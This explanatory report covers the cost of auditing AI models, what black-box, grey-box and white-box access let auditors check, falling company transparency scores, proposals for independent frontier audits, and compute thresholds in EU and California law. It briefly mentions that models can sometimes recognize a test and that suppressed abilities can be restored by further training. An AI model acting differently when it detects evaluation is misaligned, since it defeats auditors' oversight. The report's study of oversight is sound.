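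Even so, most published evaluations cost hundreds or thousands of dollars. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports that running one model once through SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, costs several hundred dollars. A related benchmark that includes images costs more than $2,200 for the most expensive model. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) lists a total cost of about $46,000 for 242 runs from a public leaderboard, or $190 each.

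Newer models don't always cost more to test. *BABA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that act on behalf of medical patients, reports that 141 runs with Claude Opus 5 cost about $770. *Video2World* (2026) ran nine agent methods on 222 tasks each, which cost about $9,700 in fees and took another 286 GPU hours to score. GPT-6 Astra had the second-highest score at about $6 per task, and more expensive methods did not consistently score higher.

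An auditor's costs also depend on how companies price their models. *FutureSim* (2026), which tests how agents respond to a replay of world events, used subscriptions at about $220 a month for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The paper suggests that paying by the token could have cost ten times as much.

These sums are still a burden for small university groups, especially when a study covers many models. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the average price of running SWE-bench Verified stayed roughly constant but reached thousands of dollars for some models. It says that such costs have helped private testing firms grow, and that these firms share only some of their results.

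Rare failures are much more expensive to find. BABA-Bench and Video2World both cost about $5 per attempt. At that price, the 3/p rule gives the following costs for ruling out a failure rate with 95% confidence:

| Failure rate to rule out | Attempts needed | Cost at $5 each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 300 | $1,500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | $150,000 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | $15 million |

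The last amount is small compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars a leading training run costs, but few outside auditors could afford it. *EarlyEval* proposes saving money by predicting whether an agent will succeed before it finishes, and *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* proposes using fewer tasks. Using fewer tasks can work for comparing models, but an auditor looking for a rare failure needs many attempts.

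### What each level of access allows

An auditor with enough money may still lack permission to examine the model. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish several levels of access:

| Access | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Answers to queries | Scores on tests, and harmful answers found by trying many inputs |
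| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities of possible next tokens | The same, with a better-guided search |
| White-box | Parameters, activations and gradients, and the ability to train the model further | Internal causes of behavior, hidden abilities, and resistance to stronger attacks |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results | Where a problem came from, and what the developer knew and did about it |

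Gradients make white-box attacks more powerful. They show how a small change to the input would change the output, so the auditor can adjust the input step by step towards a harmful answer instead of guessing. Further training can also reveal abilities that safety training has only suppressed. An auditor who can only send queries may never see these abilities, although someone who steals the model could restore them.

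Auditors can use training records to answer questions that even complete access to the finished model wouldn't settle, such as whether a model did well on a benchmark because its training data included the answers. They could also use the records to check the developer's figure for training compute, without reproducing the run or estimating its size from outside.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least black-box access, because queries provide evidence about the actual system. Queries also work the same way whatever the model's design, and they carry less risk for the developer than deeper access. The paper's claim that the results are guaranteed to reflect real use is too strong, since companies can answer auditors differently than other users and models can sometimes recognize a test.

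Developers often resist white-box access because someone could copy the model. Casper and colleagues suggest "de facto white-box" access, in which auditors run any analysis they like on the developer's computers but can't take the parameters away. This would let them use every white-box technique in the table.

None of these levels depends on how much compute went into training. A developer can share or withhold the internals and training records of a model of any size.

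### What outside testers receive

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed outside testing up to the end of 2025. Most testers had only black-box access, often through the same interface as ordinary customers. They usually had at most a few weeks to test, and often only days. When they tested a model before release, they rarely got it more than a few weeks early.

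A few organizations got more access. Government institutes in the United States and the United Kingdom, along with the non-profits METR and Apollo Research, tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release. Some of these testers saw written reasoning, internal documents, or versions of a model with fewer safeguards. They rarely if ever received training data, the model's internals, or even basic documents about its training.

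Testers lost some of their limited time to everyday technical problems. Developers restricted the number of queries, updated models partway through a test, or replaced a busy model with a weaker version without telling them. If the model changes during a test, the auditor may have to start again.

METR has since had deeper access, during its 11-week assessment of Anthropic in 2026. It had already reviewed the unredacted version of an Anthropic report on the risk that the company's models might sabotage work, and could say publicly whether the redactions were reasonable. This shows that a company can let outsiders see confidential material without publishing it. But Anthropic gave this access voluntarily, and one company's cooperation is little evidence of the access auditors get at others.

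Public disclosure fell in 2025. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* scores companies on 100 indicators of how much they publish about their main models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Companies disclosed least about training compute, training data, how people use their models, and the effects of that use. No company adequately reported how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used.

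The 2025 edition changed many indicators and added companies such as xAI and DeepSeek, so the two averages aren't directly comparable. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), which still treated this edition as the latest in October 2026, urges caution for the same reason. But new companies can't explain the whole fall, because scores also dropped at companies in both editions:

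| Company | Change in score, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | −2 |
| Anthropic | −5 |
| Google | −6 |
| OpenAI | −14 |
| Meta | −29 |
| Mistral | −37 |

Some companies also stopped publishing facts they had disclosed before. AI21 Labs reported training compute of 6e23 FLOP in 2024 but gave no figure in 2025, although it was still one of the highest scorers.

Companies that release their models' weights aren't necessarily open about anything else. Among those that do, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81 points, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open models are much more influential, averaged 30.

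### Proposals for independent audits

Brundage and colleagues propose "frontier AI audits", in which independent experts use confidential information to check a company's safety and security claims. The audits would cover the whole company, including models it uses only internally, its protection against theft, and how it makes safety decisions. At the lowest of four assurance levels, auditors would rely heavily on what the company tells them, while at the highest they could rule out serious deception.

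The proposal recommends that all frontier developers start at the lowest level, which matches the best current practice. The most advanced companies should soon reach the second level, in which auditors see more confidential information and rely less on the company's word. The upper two levels are not yet technically or organizationally feasible.

Audit results would also go out of date, because companies often change a model, or the software around it, within weeks of releasing it. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each audit to state the conditions under which its conclusions hold, with automatic monitoring to detect important changes. Less frequent reviews would cover matters that change slowly, such as how the company is run.

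Deciding who should pay for audits is a harder problem. AI companies and charitable donors currently fund most of this work, and an auditor who depends on a company for money and access has a reason to avoid harsh findings. Brundage and colleagues point to the energy company Enron, which paid its auditor $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. They suggest that insurers, regulators or an industry-wide levy could fund audits instead, but recommend more research before choosing. Several of the researchers work for organizations that test AI models and could benefit from more demand for audits, though that doesn't affect their evidence about current access.

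Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must undergo independent outside evaluation if they can find qualified evaluators. Signing is voluntary, and Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed when Brundage and colleagues wrote. The exception may also matter, because Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI. The UK's institute, with more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, is much larger than METR or Apollo Research.

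### How thresholds decide which models are examined

With so few auditors, somebody has to choose which models to examine. The EU's AI Act uses training compute to select models, and presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 1e25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and protect it against theft and attack.

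California's SB 53, passed in 2025, uses a training compute threshold of 1e26 operations. It relies mainly on published safety plans and incident reports, and it places stricter duties on developers that also have large revenues. It doesn't require an outside audit.

A fixed threshold covers more and more models as training compute grows. Suppose a developer's largest model uses 1% of the threshold, and its training compute grows by a factor of g each year. It reaches the threshold after

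t = ln 100 / ln g years

Training compute grows 100-fold in 3.3 years at 4× a year and in 2.9 years at 5×. At these rates, a threshold that only the largest model crosses today will, in about three years, cover models with 1% of the compute of the largest model at that time. According to Rahman and colleagues, only two models were above 1e23 FLOP in 2020, but developers released more than 40 such models in 2023 alone.

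Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected the number above 1e26. It first projected the size of the largest run from investment, hardware prices and run length. It then assumed that the other models would be spread out below the largest one much as they had been in the past, and varied the assumptions to produce three scenarios:

| Scenario | Models above 1e26 FLOP by the start of 2027 | By 2030 |
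|---|---|---|
| Conservative | about 10 | 61 |
| Median | about 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | about 80 | 528 |

The median scenario assumes compute grows 4.6× a year and the largest cluster costs $200 billion by 2030. If growth slows around 2028, fewer models will cross the threshold. The projections cover only notable models with a new training run, so DeepSeek-R1 and the model it was built on count as one. A law that counted every modified version separately would cover more models.

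Far fewer than 30 models above 1e26 FLOP are on the public record. Epoch AI's list from mid-2025 has two: Grok 3 at 4.6e26 and, speculatively, Claude Opus 4 at 1.5e26. Later estimates add Grok 4, Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra, for a total of five. GPT-4.5 may be a sixth. It is listed at 6.4e25, but Epoch AI's later cost estimate would put it well above 1e26.

Five or six models is below even the conservative scenario, but the count is incomplete because many large models released in 2026 have no public estimate of their training compute. Fewer companies than expected may have trained models at this scale, or companies may have disclosed too little for anyone to tell. Regulators are better placed than outsiders to find out, since they can require developers to report training compute.

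There are far more models above Europe's lower threshold. Epoch AI's list already had 33 in mid-2025, and GovAI's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. That growth would mean 20 to 78 new models a year. If 300 people worldwide did nothing but assess them, they could spend between 4 and 15 person-years on each model. That is plenty of time for testing through an interface, but much less generous for audits of whole companies. This estimate assumes that the work is spread evenly and that every developer gives auditors access.

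Regulators could limit the workload by raising the threshold as models grow. In Epoch AI's median scenario, a threshold set at a tenth of the compute of the largest run would cover about 11 of the roughly 162 notable models released in 2030. But smaller models don't become safer when a larger one appears, so a moving threshold could end oversight of a dangerous model.

### Thresholds as a first filter

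*Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) makes the most detailed case for compute thresholds. Heim and Koessler argue that regulators should use a threshold to choose which models to look at, then use tests and risk assessments to decide which safeguards each model needs. EU law already works this way for online platforms, where 45 million monthly users triggers a risk assessment.

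Compute suits this purpose because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is still time to require precautions such as better security. It is also easy to calculate, and a cloud provider can verify it without seeing the model or its data. A developer can manipulate a test score more easily than it can cut compute without making the model worse. Because compute is expensive, a high threshold mostly exempts small companies.

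Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude measure of risk. More compute lowers a model's prediction error, lower error usually means greater capabilities, and greater capabilities usually mean more risk. Each relationship is imperfect, so the overall one is weaker. For illustration, if each had a correlation of 0.8 and nothing else connected them, the correlation between compute and risk would be

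0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51

This is good enough to decide which models to test, but not to decide which are dangerous, because a small model trained on specialized data could be more dangerous than a much larger general one.

Their advice to count only pre-training is now out of date for some models. They argued that fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute, so including it would make little difference, and that measuring it for every modified version would be impractical. Post-training now takes a much larger share in some models. If a developer uses 8e24 FLOP for pre-training and 4e24 for reinforcement learning, the model is above the EU's threshold only if both count. An explanatory passage in the AI Act includes fine-tuning and synthetic data generation, and California's law also counts later training. Their practical concern still applies to the many small companies that make minor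 changes to somebody else's model.

Better algorithms weaken a fixed threshold in another way. If they make compute three times as effective each year, as Epoch AI estimates, a developer can match a model that took 1e25 FLOP with only

1e25 / 3³ = 3.7e23 FLOP

three years later. The new model would be as capable but far below the threshold. That is a reason to lower the threshold over time. On the other hand, cheaper computing brings more small developers above it, and regulators may learn that models of a certain size pose little risk, which are reasons to raise it. Heim and Koessler conclude that regulators will have to review the threshold regularly, since it isn't obvious in which direction it should move.

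Inference is harder to account for, because spending more compute on each answer can make a model more capable without adding to its training compute. The same model could therefore be fairly harmless with little compute per question and dangerous with a lot, while staying on the same side of the training-compute threshold. Brundage and colleagues avoid this problem by defining frontier AI by performance, as any general-purpose system no more than a year behind the best. But applying that definition requires testing the system, and the tester has to choose how much compute to give it. Heim and Koessler instead propose keeping the compute threshold and adding others, such as test results to catch unusually capable models and user numbers to catch the most widely used ones.
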